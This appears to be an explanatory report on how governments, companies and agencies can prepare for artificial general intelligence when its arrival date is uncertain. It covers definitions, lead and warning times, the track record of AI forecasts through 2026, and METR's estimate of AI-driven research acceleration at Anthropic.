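# Preparing institutions for artificial general intelligence when its arrival date is uncertain

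## The problem of preparing for an event without a date

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that performs most economically valuable cognitive work at or above human level. Experts disagree about when anyone will build it, and a few think someone already has. Governments, companies and public agencies would need years for many of their possible preparations, such as passing laws, training staff and agreeing on technical standards. They can predict fairly well how long these preparations will take, but not when AGI will arrive.

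Leaders have to commit money and people before they know when AGI will arrive. A minister, a chief executive and the head of a public agency might hear from one adviser that it may come next year and from another that 2050 is more likely. The minister has a benefits reform that would take most of a parliamentary term. The chief executive must decide this quarter how many junior staff to recruit for work that AI might be doing by the time they finish training. The agency head is about to sign a seven-year software contract.

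European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen recalled in the *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference* (2025, republished by the transatlantic chamber of commerce EACCNY) that the officials who negotiated the EU's current seven-year budget had expected AI to approach human reasoning only around 2050. She said, "Now we expect this to happen already next year." Those officials had allocated 90 percent of the money in advance and left less than 4 percent flexible.

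### From the fringe to the agenda

In the 1990s, a lean period for AI research, anyone who talked of building real thinking machines risked ridicule. "People thought you were a nutcase," Ben Goertzel, an early AGI researcher, told the journalist George Musser (2026) in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*. Funders took up the subject before politicians did. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) announced that Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, planned to make the risks of advanced AI a major priority. OpenAI wrote AGI into its charter in 2018. According to press reports cited in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed by 2023, in a commercial contract, that OpenAI would have achieved AGI only once its systems could generate at least $100 billion in profits.

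In December 2025, *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn et al., 2025) described AGI as having moved from speculation to the centre of political debate, and urged the European Commission's president to order a dedicated preparedness report. Nine months later, OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI, "I do think we're there", and Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker NVIDIA, said that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) pointed out that neither man specified a definition or a test. In contrast to these claims, OpenAI's statement of principles had shifted its focus away from AGI that spring. The new text, from chief executive Sam Altman, seems less about a future AGI and more about present questions of power, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026).

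### Three terms

The most common definitions of AGI are based on the work a system can do. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Negele and colleagues require only that AI match humans at cognitive work. A system confined to a computer could therefore meet their definition but not OpenAI's, because it could not do jobs such as nursing and plumbing. OpenAI has also used other definitions. *Planning for AGI and beyond* describes AGI as "generally smarter than humans", without mentioning work, and OpenAI's reported contract with Microsoft defines it by profit.

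Other researchers think work is the wrong thing to measure. François Chollet, who designed the ARC-AGI series of reasoning tests, defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues borrow from human psychometrics and score AI against a well-educated adult in ten cognitive domains; on their scale, GPT-5 (2025) scored 57 percent. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser that AGI arrived with the first large language models, because they could do things nobody had trained them to do. The same system can therefore count as AGI under one definition but not another, a problem *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) criticizes. The AGI Society found no generally accepted test, and *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), from Google DeepMind, treats the lack of agreed measurement as an obstacle to governing the technology.

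In crisis exercises that the research organisation RAND ran in 2024, participants made widely different policy recommendations depending on how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026).

The term *transformative AI* is an attempt to avoid the quarrel by focusing on effects. Karnofsky defined it as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, whatever its abilities. A system that only did science, or only surveillance, could qualify. The more detailed version of the definition partly returns to abilities, since one way to qualify is to be able to do the tasks behind most of the world's full-time jobs, or over half its wages, at roughly the cost of employing people. Open Philanthropy later admitted that most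 people who encountered the short definition misunderstood it, partly because it sounds like talk of a "fourth industrial revolution". The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *ETAI White Paper* (2024) credits the term to Karnofsky but adds that the transition would take far less time than the earlier revolutions did. The 2016 definitions don't include this condition, which matters a great deal to anyone planning a response.

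*Superintelligence* is AI that exceeds the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Generality and level of ability are separate dimensions, though people often conflate superintelligence with AGI. A pocket calculator, as Musser observes, is superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models were general but could barely write coherently.

### Capability, deployment, transformation

Two people who agree on a definition of AGI may still be predicting the dates of different events. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three stages: a capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it; organisations then build it into products and everyday work; and eventually it has measurable effects on productivity, jobs or national security.

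Electricity shows how long a technology's economic effects can lag behind its arrival. Commercial power stations opened in the early 1880s, but factory owners took up electric motors slowly. Many early adopters replaced the steam engine with one large motor and kept the old shafts and belts. The big gains came after owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the flow of work. For much of American industry, that was in the 1920s. Sarma and colleagues put the lag between first adoption and sector-wide productivity gains at two to four decades. An engineer could therefore reasonably date the electrical age to 1882 and an economist to 1922.

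Institutions cannot safely count on the same delay for AI. Software can be adopted without rebuilding a factory, and ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of launch. Sufficiently capable AI might also help organisations adopt it. But rapid sign-ups are a poor measure of how deeply an organisation has changed its work, and regulation, liability and habit still slow adoption.

The first gap, between when a capability exists and when it is released, is already visible. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluid flow. The AGI Society noted that, by OpenAI's account, an internal model more capable than the newly released Astra had produced the proof, and the company then used Astra to verify it. So for some period a company had a capability that no minister or agency could observe in use.

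### Why this is deep uncertainty

Institutions can plan for some events without knowing their dates. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, which people can calculate, from uncertainty, which they cannot. An insurer faces risk because it does not know which houses will burn next year but knows from long records roughly how many will. Uncertainty in the ordinary sense means that the possible outcomes are known but their probabilities are not, as when a firm has no basis for working out the odds that a rival will enter its market.

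RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* defines deep uncertainty as a situation in which experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, how the system works, what the probabilities are, or how to value the outcomes. Any one of these conditions is enough, and AGI meets all three.

Events have not yet settled any forecast of AGI, so nobody can check who is good at making them. Forecasters can build up a record on smaller questions, such as next year's test scores, but Sarma and colleagues warn that accuracy there may not carry over. They also report that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions, so differences in wording or information cannot fully explain the disagreement. Values divide people further, since a security official and a venture capitalist could accept the same forecast and still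 want different responses.

People also disagree about what counts as artificial general intelligence, so a probability that it will arrive has no agreed meaning. Two advisers who both put the odds at even may have different machines in mind.

Forecasts about technology, unlike weather forecasts, can also change what they describe. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's law, Gordon Moore's observation about the steady growth in the number of components on a chip. Chipmakers worked to keep up with it as a shared schedule, and Moore came to call it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". A widely believed early date for AGI could speed its arrival by attracting money and researchers, but it could also delay it by frightening legislators into restrictions.

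Deep uncertainty does not stop anyone from stating a probability. Karnofsky stated one in 2016, in the same post where he placed the arrival of transformative AI among developments "nearly impossible to forecast". But the minister at the briefing has no shared basis for preferring one adviser's odds to the other's. A leader can still know quite a lot about the direction of AI development while knowing very little about the year AGI will arrive. Sarma and colleagues rate the trends in computing power and investment as robust signals, and specific arrival dates as weak ones.

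### Lead time and warning time

Two durations determine whether a preparation is ready when people need it. Its *lead time* runs from the decision to make it until it works. The *warning time* runs from the appearance of evidence that convinces decision makers until the event.

Suppose preparation takes time L, and convincing evidence that AGI is coming appears a time W before it arrives. A leader who waits for that evidence before starting will be ready in time only if L is no longer than W. If L is longer, the preparation will be late by L − W. To finish on time, the leader has to start at least that long before the evidence is convincing, and must justify the decision with weaker evidence.

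A government might want both a team of specialists to test new AI models for dangerous abilities and an income-support scheme for people whose jobs AI takes over. It can put together the team fairly fast. Britain announced an AI taskforce in April 2023 and had turned it into an AI Safety Institute by November. Income support takes longer. Sarma and colleagues write that enhanced unemployment insurance, retraining capacity and portable benefits need "years of legislative and administrative work". Britain's Universal Credit, which merged six existing benefits, became law in 2012, and officials were still moving claimants onto it in 2025.

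Suppose the team takes one year to set up, the income scheme takes six, and the warning time between convincing evidence and AGI's arrival is two years. The government can then wait for the evidence before it hires anyone, and the team will be ready a year before AGI arrives. But it must start on the income scheme four years before the evidence appears. If the warning time were six months, it would have to start both before the evidence appeared.

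| Preparation | Lead time | Latest start with 2 years' warning | Latest start with 6 months' warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation team | 1 year | 1 year after convincing evidence | 6 months before it |
| Income-support scheme | 6 years | 4 years before it | 5 years 6 months before it |

RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* states that the tools for a crisis "must be developed long before that crisis arrives". The slower preparations have to start even earlier, before most people believe a crisis is coming. Whether an early start is worthwhile if AGI comes late is a separate question, which depends on how institutions should choose between acting and waiting.

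Warning time is by far the harder of the two durations to estimate. It depends partly on what a given leader will accept as evidence. A leader who rejected Huang's announcement in September 2026 because it came without a test might be convinced only after AGI arrives, leaving a warning time of zero or less. Slow official reporting also shortens it. The International AI Safety Report, an annual assessment for governments, came out in January 2025 and needed two updates before the year ended because AI capabilities were advancing too fast for an annual schedule.

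Warning time also depends on which of the three stages a preparation has to be ready for. The evaluation team must be at work when a dangerous capability first exists. The income scheme must be running when jobs start to disappear in large numbers, so the government can treat the capability as a warning. If the gap between those stages resembles the one for electricity, six years is not a problem. But if AI automates a wide range of office work soon after it becomes able to, a government that waits for job losses will still be passing the law when people are out of work.

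### What each leader controls

Ministers control the broadest measures, which are usually also the slowest. They propose laws and budgets, and in a crisis they can use emergency powers that an earlier legislature has granted. A chief executive controls investment and staffing, and at an AI company also decides whether to release a model. That decision can take an afternoon, while a new data centre takes years. The head of an agency sets technical standards and decides what the agency buys, but generally has to ask others for money and legal authority. An agency that wants to test a model before release also needs the developer to give it access.

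Institutions do not all get the same warning that artificial general intelligence is approaching. As Sarma and colleagues note, the best evidence on how much AI is speeding up AI research is in internal records that AI companies do not share. The chief executive of a leading AI company may therefore be convinced months before a minister is, even though the minister needs more time because government measures take longer to prepare.

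Few ministers, chief executives or agency heads stay in their posts long. Britain created its technology department in February 2023, and three secretaries of state had led it by September 2025, not counting maternity cover. A six-year income scheme would outlast most of the ministers who could start it. Chief executives of large listed companies tend to last somewhat longer, very roughly five to seven years. Agency heads vary the most. Many political appointees in the United States leave after two or three years, but Congress set the FBI director's term at ten years so that it would outlast a president's time in office.

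## How well AI forecasts have matched events

A minister whose advisers give dates as far apart as next year and 2050 can at least ask how they reached them. Advisers usually draw on surveys of researchers, standing panels of experts, prediction markets, models of computing power, or extrapolation from the length of task that AI can complete. None of these methods has yet been tested against the arrival of AGI itself. But forecasters also made many shorter-term predictions for 2025 and 2026, and enough of the outcomes are now known to allow some scoring. Most of those forecasters expected slower progress than occurred.

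### Surveys of researchers

The most quoted forecast dates come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports the answers that 2,778 researchers with recent papers at leading AI venues gave in October 2023.

Each respondent gave three pairs of year and probability for a milestone, for instance a 10 percent chance within ten years, 50 percent within 30 and 90 percent within 80. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's three points. They then averaged the curves of all N respondents,

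F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + F_N(t)] / N,

and reported the year t in which the average reaches 50 percent. People usually call this the median, but it is not the date that the middle researcher gave. If half the respondents were sure that the milestone would come by 2035 and half were sure that it would not come before 2100, the average curve would sit at 50 percent for 65 years, and the headline date could fall anywhere in between. Real answers are less extreme, but they do vary widely. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both the fitting and the averaging require judgement calls.

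Grace and colleagues asked about two milestones that sound almost the same. One was machines able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The other, "full automation of labour", was machines able to do every occupation better and more cheaply. In both cases they told respondents to think about feasibility and ignore adoption. These are the years by which respondents gave an even chance:

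| Survey | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

In 2023, the forecast dates for machines being able to do every task and every job were 69 years apart, even though an occupation is a bundle of tasks and a machine that could do every task should be able to do every job. Grace and colleagues do not know why the dates differed. One possible reason is that, before giving a date, people asked about occupations had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then think of a job likely to be among the last to be automated. This may have brought difficult cases to mind.

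The forecasts also depended on how the question was asked. When Grace and colleagues asked in what year there would be an even chance of machines doing every task, respondents put it 17 years away. When asked instead how likely this was by particular years, their answers implied an even chance in 34 years. A leader could therefore quote either 2040 or 2057 from the same survey.

Many policy readers will see these figures in the RAND report by Sarma and colleagues. Language models drafted most of the report, and human researchers then checked and revised the drafts. The report gives the dates 2047 and 2116 correctly, but it says full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. Grace and colleagues told respondents the opposite. The error could lead readers to treat the 69-year gap between those dates as an estimate of how slowly the technology will spread, when much of the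 gap may come from wording. Sarma and colleagues also put the effect of framing at 10 to 15 years, slightly less than the 17 years that Grace and colleagues measured for the task question. They describe expert forecasts as moving from mid-century towards the near term, though the survey date barely changed between 2016 and 2022 and then moved to 2047.

Researchers' typical forecast has been fairly stable for a decade. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, polled experts in 2012 and 2013 and found an even chance of high-level machine intelligence around 2040 to 2050. Surveys like these can show what informed people think and when they change their minds, as many did in the year after ChatGPT came out, but not whether the respondents are good at forecasting. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents are experts in AI research, not in predicting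 its future.

AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 but did not release the results until September 2026. More than 1,000 researchers took part, according to *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). Their median date for AI to solve an open mathematics problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a $1 million reward, was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem.

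### Expert panels and markets

A panel that answers every month avoids some of this delay. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) tracks what computer scientists, economists, technologists and the public believe about AI, and why (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). LEAP also includes superforecasters, people with a record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions.

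LEAP's eighth wave, which ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026, covered AGI, defined as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the job's useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A system that met this standard in every such occupation except tax law would not qualify.

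The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the median expert's probability of AGI before 2100 as 80 percent. If AGI does arrive by then, experts put the chance that it comes by 2039 at 25 percent, by 2050 at 50 percent and by 2065 at 75 percent. Superforecasters also gave 80 percent, with a median year of 2047.

The year 2050 is easy to misquote because it is conditional on AGI arriving this century. Multiplying the 80 percent chance that AGI arrives this century by the 50 percent chance that, if so, it arrives by 2050 gives roughly a 40 percent chance by 2050. The same calculation gives about 20 percent by 2039. These figures are only a rough guide because they multiply medians from different answers. The overall chance reaches 50 percent when the conditional probability reaches 62.5 percent, which happens between 2050 and 2065.

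LEAP asked panelists when more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists, not when it would exist, because there is no accepted test for AGI. This kind of question has caused confusion before. In an earlier wave, experts estimated what share of the panel would say in 2030 that a "rapid progress" scenario best matched events, and the average answer was 23 percent. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reported this as a 23 percent chance that the scenario would come true. But someone who thinks rapid progress very unlikely may still expect a quarter of the panel to say it happened. A commenter on *Introducing LEAP*, the launch announcement, noted that the institute corrected the wording in its report after criticism from a blogger who writes as titotal.

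In prediction markets, traders buy contracts that pay $1 if, for example, AGI arrives by 2035, so a price of 40 cents implies a probability of about 40 percent. On sites such as Metaculus, members submit forecasts without betting money, and the site combines the forecasts and scores their accuracy. Both update within hours of news. But the price of a distant contract is a weak signal, since traders must lock up their money for years and may doubt that winnings will matter in a world with AGI. Forecasts of both kinds also apply only to the rule the organisers wrote for settling the question. Sarma and colleagues place the central estimates of markets, and of models based on computing power, in the 2030s. They also report that forecasts on Metaculus-style questions went from 50 years away to five, counting from 2025. That summary combines questions with easier and harder tests, so it deserves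 less weight than the survey numbers.

### Computing power and task length

To forecast the arrival date from computing power, a modeller estimates how much computation it would take to train an AI with the required ability, then projects when a company will have that much. Better algorithms count as extra computation because they get more from the same chips. If the requirement is R times today's level and effective computation grows by a factor of g each year, the wait is log R / log g years. With a requirement 100,000 times today's level and tenfold annual growth, the wait is five years. If the true requirement is 1,000 times higher, the wait is eight years.

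Modellers can estimate the growth rate from data on chips, spending and research, but they have to guess the requirement for AGI because nobody has built it yet. Changing that number moves the forecast date by years, and readers may not notice that a precise-looking date depends on a guess.

A simpler method extrapolates from task length. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, times human experts on software tasks and runs an AI on the same tasks. It then estimates the AI's task time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by the experts' time, at which the AI succeeds 50 or 80 percent of the time. If the horizon keeps doubling every D months, it will grow from H₀ to a target H in D × log₂(H/H₀) months.

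In May 2026 METR put the 80 percent horizon of a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. Reaching a working year of 2,000 hours would take a little over nine more doublings. That would happen in mid-2029 if the horizon doubled every four months, or in late 2031 if it doubled every seven. Raising the target to three working years would add between six months and a year.

Forecasters do change these inputs by that much. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) forecasts when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Between late 2025 and April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, cut his estimate of the necessary horizon from three years to one because a new model had been impressive, and cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to four. His median date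 moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The new date is earlier than the simple sum suggests because the forecasting model also allows progress to speed up. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the same data, gives a median of three years to AGI, even though it predicts that the current pace will slow.

The horizon depends heavily on which tasks are tested. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimated that AI's 50 percent horizon was about 20 times longer on software tasks whose results are cheap and easy to check than on METR's set, where its author had expected it to be about four times longer. On ordinary tasks inside AI companies, the horizon seemed to be a third to half as long as on METR's set.

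In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) looked beyond software, asking experienced workers to judge AI's output on more than 6,000 text-based tasks from a US government list of occupations. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, AI's success rate rose from roughly 60 percent in spring 2024 to over 70 percent by the third quarter of 2025. They project success rates of 88 to 97 percent on most such tasks by 2030 if the trend holds. Success here means minimally sufficient quality, a much lower standard than LEAP's 90th-percentile professional.

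### What forecasters expected and what happened

Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who also forecasts for LEAP, compared predictions, including Todd's own, with about 18 months of AI progress. The table combines that review with results from the Forecasting Research Institute and from *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, in which Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded a scenario they had helped write. FrontierMath tests AI on very hard mathematics problems with known answers, LiveCodeBench Pro on competitive programming problems, and SWE-bench Verified on fixing real software bugs.

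| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | Todd: 32% | 40% by end of 2025; 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score, end of 2026 | Todd: 23% | 53% by end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | Experts 3.4 hours; superforecasters 3.5; public 3 | 3 hours 6 minutes by May 2026 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic combined annualised revenue, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
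| Largest AI company's annualised revenue, September 2026 | *AI 2027*: $38 billion | About $65 billion |
| AI solves a problem of Millennium Prize rank | Researchers: about 2054 | OpenAI published a solution in September 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | Most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified score, mid-2025 | *AI 2027*: 85% | 74.5% |
| Large effects on GDP and employment by late 2026 | Most forecasters: no | No |

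Todd was more optimistic about the mathematics and programming tests than most of the panel, so the typical forecast for those tests was even further off. The worst misses were in mathematics. In LEAP's first results, the most optimistic quarter of experts gave an 81 percent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, and the least optimistic quarter gave 30 percent. Todd had put the chance of this happening by the end of 2027 at 7 percent. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few to foresee it, in a July 2025 forecast that the AI critic Gary Marcus called "pure fantasy".

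The error in the time-horizon forecasts is smaller than it first looks. The Mythos result passed the public's median forecast for the end of the year and fell just short of the experts' and superforecasters' medians. The result is still awkward for the forecasters because METR published it while the survey was open, with more than seven months of the year left.

Todd attributes many of the early misses to uncertainty at the start of 2025, when nobody could tell whether the faster AI progress of 2024 would last. Todd's forecasts often fell halfway between the old pace and the new one, but the faster pace continued. Todd also admits misreading benchmark scores. Early in a test's life, going from 2 percent to 4 percent can represent as much progress as going from 10 percent to 20 percent.

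Some forecasts were accurate or too fast. Respondents to a 2025 forecasting survey expected the best SWE-bench Verified score to reach 88 percent by the end of that year, but it reached only 81 percent. Todd's median forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may also be too high. Most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little visible effect on the wider economy so far. A leader who believed the fastest capability forecasts and planned for mass unemployment by 2026 would have made a serious mistake.

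According to Todd, superforecasters and the general public have underestimated AI the most, and AI experts somewhat less. Superforecasters have also changed their minds the most. Among panelists who answered in both summer 2025 and spring 2026, they raised their estimate of AI's impact by 2040 about twice as much as experts did. Despite their worse recent record, superforecasters now expect AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80 percent success by 2028, while experts expect this by 2030 and the public by 2037.

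### The *AI 2027* scenario and the heads of AI companies

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, described in detail how AI might progress from 2025 to superintelligence by the end of 2027. They chose 2027 because they thought it was the most likely year, though their median estimates were later. Many readers missed this distinction, which Kokotajlo and colleagues added to the web page in November 2025.

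Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their scenario by comparing the pace of real progress with the pace it predicted. If a rise predicted to take six months takes nine, progress is running at two-thirds of the predicted pace. In February 2026 they put overall progress for 2025 at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, and in July they revised that to about 75 percent. By October, Todd was citing their range of 70 to 90 percent and calling the scenario one of the most accurate forecasts. That judgement is reasonable, but Lifland and Kokotajlo were grading their own work, and some of the scoring depends on their choices. For example, progress on time horizons ran at 1.04 times the pace of the model they had meant to use, but 0.66 times the pace of the curve they published, which contained an error. They also found that AI was speeding up software research less than they had predicted, mainly because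 they had lowered their estimate of the initial speed-up.

The heads of AI companies have given the earliest dates. When *AI 2027* came out, the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had each predicted AGI within five years. Anthropic had also forecast "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* tries to make that forecast precise enough to test, and describes it as unlikely to come true.

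Scorekeepers disagree about how these executives have done. Todd finds them only slightly too optimistic: someone who expected their six-month promises to take six to 18 months would have done well. AI Forecast Ledger (2026), an anonymous scorecard, had settled five prominent forecasts by September 2026 and counted four as misses. Three of those were claims about 2025: AI writing 90 percent of code, AI smarter than any human, and AI agents joining the workforce. Five forecasts are a very small sample, and the ledger deliberately covers the most attention-grabbing ones. The two verdicts are also closer than they look, because the ledger counts a prediction that comes true a year late as a miss, whereas Todd gives it most of the credit. A year's error matters little to a minister building a scheme over six years, but a great deal to a chief executive who has cancelled this year's graduate intake.

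### The revisions of November 2026

On November 5, 2026, METR published the first detailed outside estimate of how much AI is speeding up the work of an AI company. Its staff had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

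The main measurement is an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. On Anthropic's version, growth since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR's staff guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR's staff were confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the acceleration, and that they saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

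Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. Anthropic's public account had been firmer than its private one. In August it said publicly that the speed-up was "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and allowed that the true figure might be higher, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early warning threshold.

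Some forecasters moved their dates within days. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculated that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, made the most detailed revision. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred from METR's figures that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up that large by November.

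They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027, meaning AI so good at research that a company would choose it over the best human team in the world working without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to outperform top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks will exist before 2028. Both forecasts assume nobody deliberately slows development. They support them with several extrapolations that point to dates between early 2027 and mid-2028. Most of these use the same few months of data about the same company, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it appears.

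In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) describes largely accepting METR's findings at first and then having second thoughts. The main objection is that the findings don't address a common reason for expecting AGI late. People who expect it late often grant that AI may automate AI research, but they doubt that an AI that excels at research could go on to master everything else, because data from other fields may be slow to collect. METR measured acceleration only in AI research, so a person who doubted that later step in October has no new reason to stop doubting it.

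Tadepalli also questions how much of the acceleration comes from AI. METR ruled out training computation as the explanation, but not the computation researchers use for experiments. In one published model, doubling experimental computation would by itself make progress 1.24 times as fast, and a company whose researchers had become more productive would have strong reason to give them more of it.

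In informal polls at Anthropic, the speed-up that staff reported in their own work reached 12 times. Tadepalli calculates that even a sevenfold speed-up would mean that Anthropic should prefer losing 98 percent of its researchers to losing its AI models. When OpenAI asked its researchers about such a trade, the median answer was to give up 40 percent of headcount to keep the latest models, which implies a speed-up of about 1.3 times. But OpenAI's question compared the latest models with GPT-5.2, an earlier model, rather than with no AI, so 1.3 probably understates the total effect of AI.

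There are good reasons to distrust such self-reports. In METR's *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025), software developers who used early-2025 AI tools took 19 percent longer on their tasks but believed the tools had made them faster. METR (2026) also criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report for relying on a small, loosely worded staff survey.

Tadepalli's last piece of evidence is Google DeepMind. Six months earlier, its public models were far behind those of OpenAI and Anthropic, and Tadepalli no longer considered it a contender. Its newest Gemini models have since caught up with its rivals' public models, although its published results on research automation look more like OpenAI's than like METR's account of Anthropic. Tadepalli argues that if DeepMind could catch up without an acceleration like Anthropic's, then help from AI does not yet determine which lab leads. Tadepalli concedes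 that DeepMind's unreleased models are probably still behind.

Forecasters had earlier rated a threefold speed-up in progress as unlikely. In a pilot study described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), AI forecasting experts gave a median 20 percent chance that six years of progress would soon happen in two, and superforecasters gave 8 percent. METR's central estimate is a twofold speed-up at one company, still short of threefold.

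Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, takes a position between the two camps. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent, and he criticizes other forecasters for waiting for METR before believing what the companies had been saying for months.

### From short-term accuracy to an AGI date

Most forecasters expected less AI progress by 2026 than occurred, which is some reason to think their AGI forecasts are also too late and that the minister should subtract some years from 2050. Anyone who expected a Millennium-level proof in 2054 was relying on a view of AI that turned out to be wrong, and should reconsider other dates based on that view. But it is much harder to establish how many years to subtract.

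Forecasters can only be scored on questions that have been resolved, and these are disproportionately about benchmarks with checkable answers. AI companies can train their models on this kind of problem because a computer can check the model's answers. The Redwood Research estimate suggests how much this helps. Forecasters did reasonably well on GDP and employment, where AI's effects depend on whole organisations changing how they work. LEAP's definition of AGI covers every non-physical occupation, including many where answers can't be checked automatically, and the recent misses are weak evidence of how soon AI will master those occupations.

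The misses also have a common cause. If n forecasts have an average correlation of ρ, they carry about as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. For nine questions and an illustrative correlation of 0.6, that is about one and a half. Todd's explanation, that everyone misjudged whether the faster trend would last, suggests that the real correlation is high. Someone who got nearly everything right by betting on the faster trend in early 2025 might get nearly everything wrong if progress slows in 2028.

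Company heads have seen unreleased models and internal data, but they are also raising money from people who want to hear that AGI is near. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), based on interviews with 25 leading researchers in 2025, found that academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than staff at AI companies. The gap could reflect better information at the companies, self-interest, or the tendency of people who expect AGI soon to work for the companies trying to build it. The executives' fairly good record so far makes it less likely that their forecasts are pure salesmanship. That record doesn't settle the question for AGI, because a chief executive who is wrong about next year's product soon faces the consequences, while one who is wrong about 2029 may already have raised the money.

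Forecasts can influence what they predict, so some of the evidence for early dates may be circular. Sarma and colleagues treat investment as a useful signal, but where an early forecast attracted the money, the rise in investment is partly a result of that forecast. Benchmark scores can have the same problem, because developers have reason to train for the tests that forecasters watch closely.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues published their forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 together with a call for an industry-wide pause. The forecast assumed no deliberate slowdown. If companies or governments agreed to a pause, a superhuman AI researcher would probably not arrive in 2027, but that would not prove the forecast wrong, and nobody could ever check its accuracy.

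## What officials and executives expect

Very few surveys have asked people in government when they expect AGI. The most detailed comes from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank. It asked 111 US national security practitioners more than 70 questions between April 30 and July 15, 2026 (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, *AI and the Future of National Security*, 2026).

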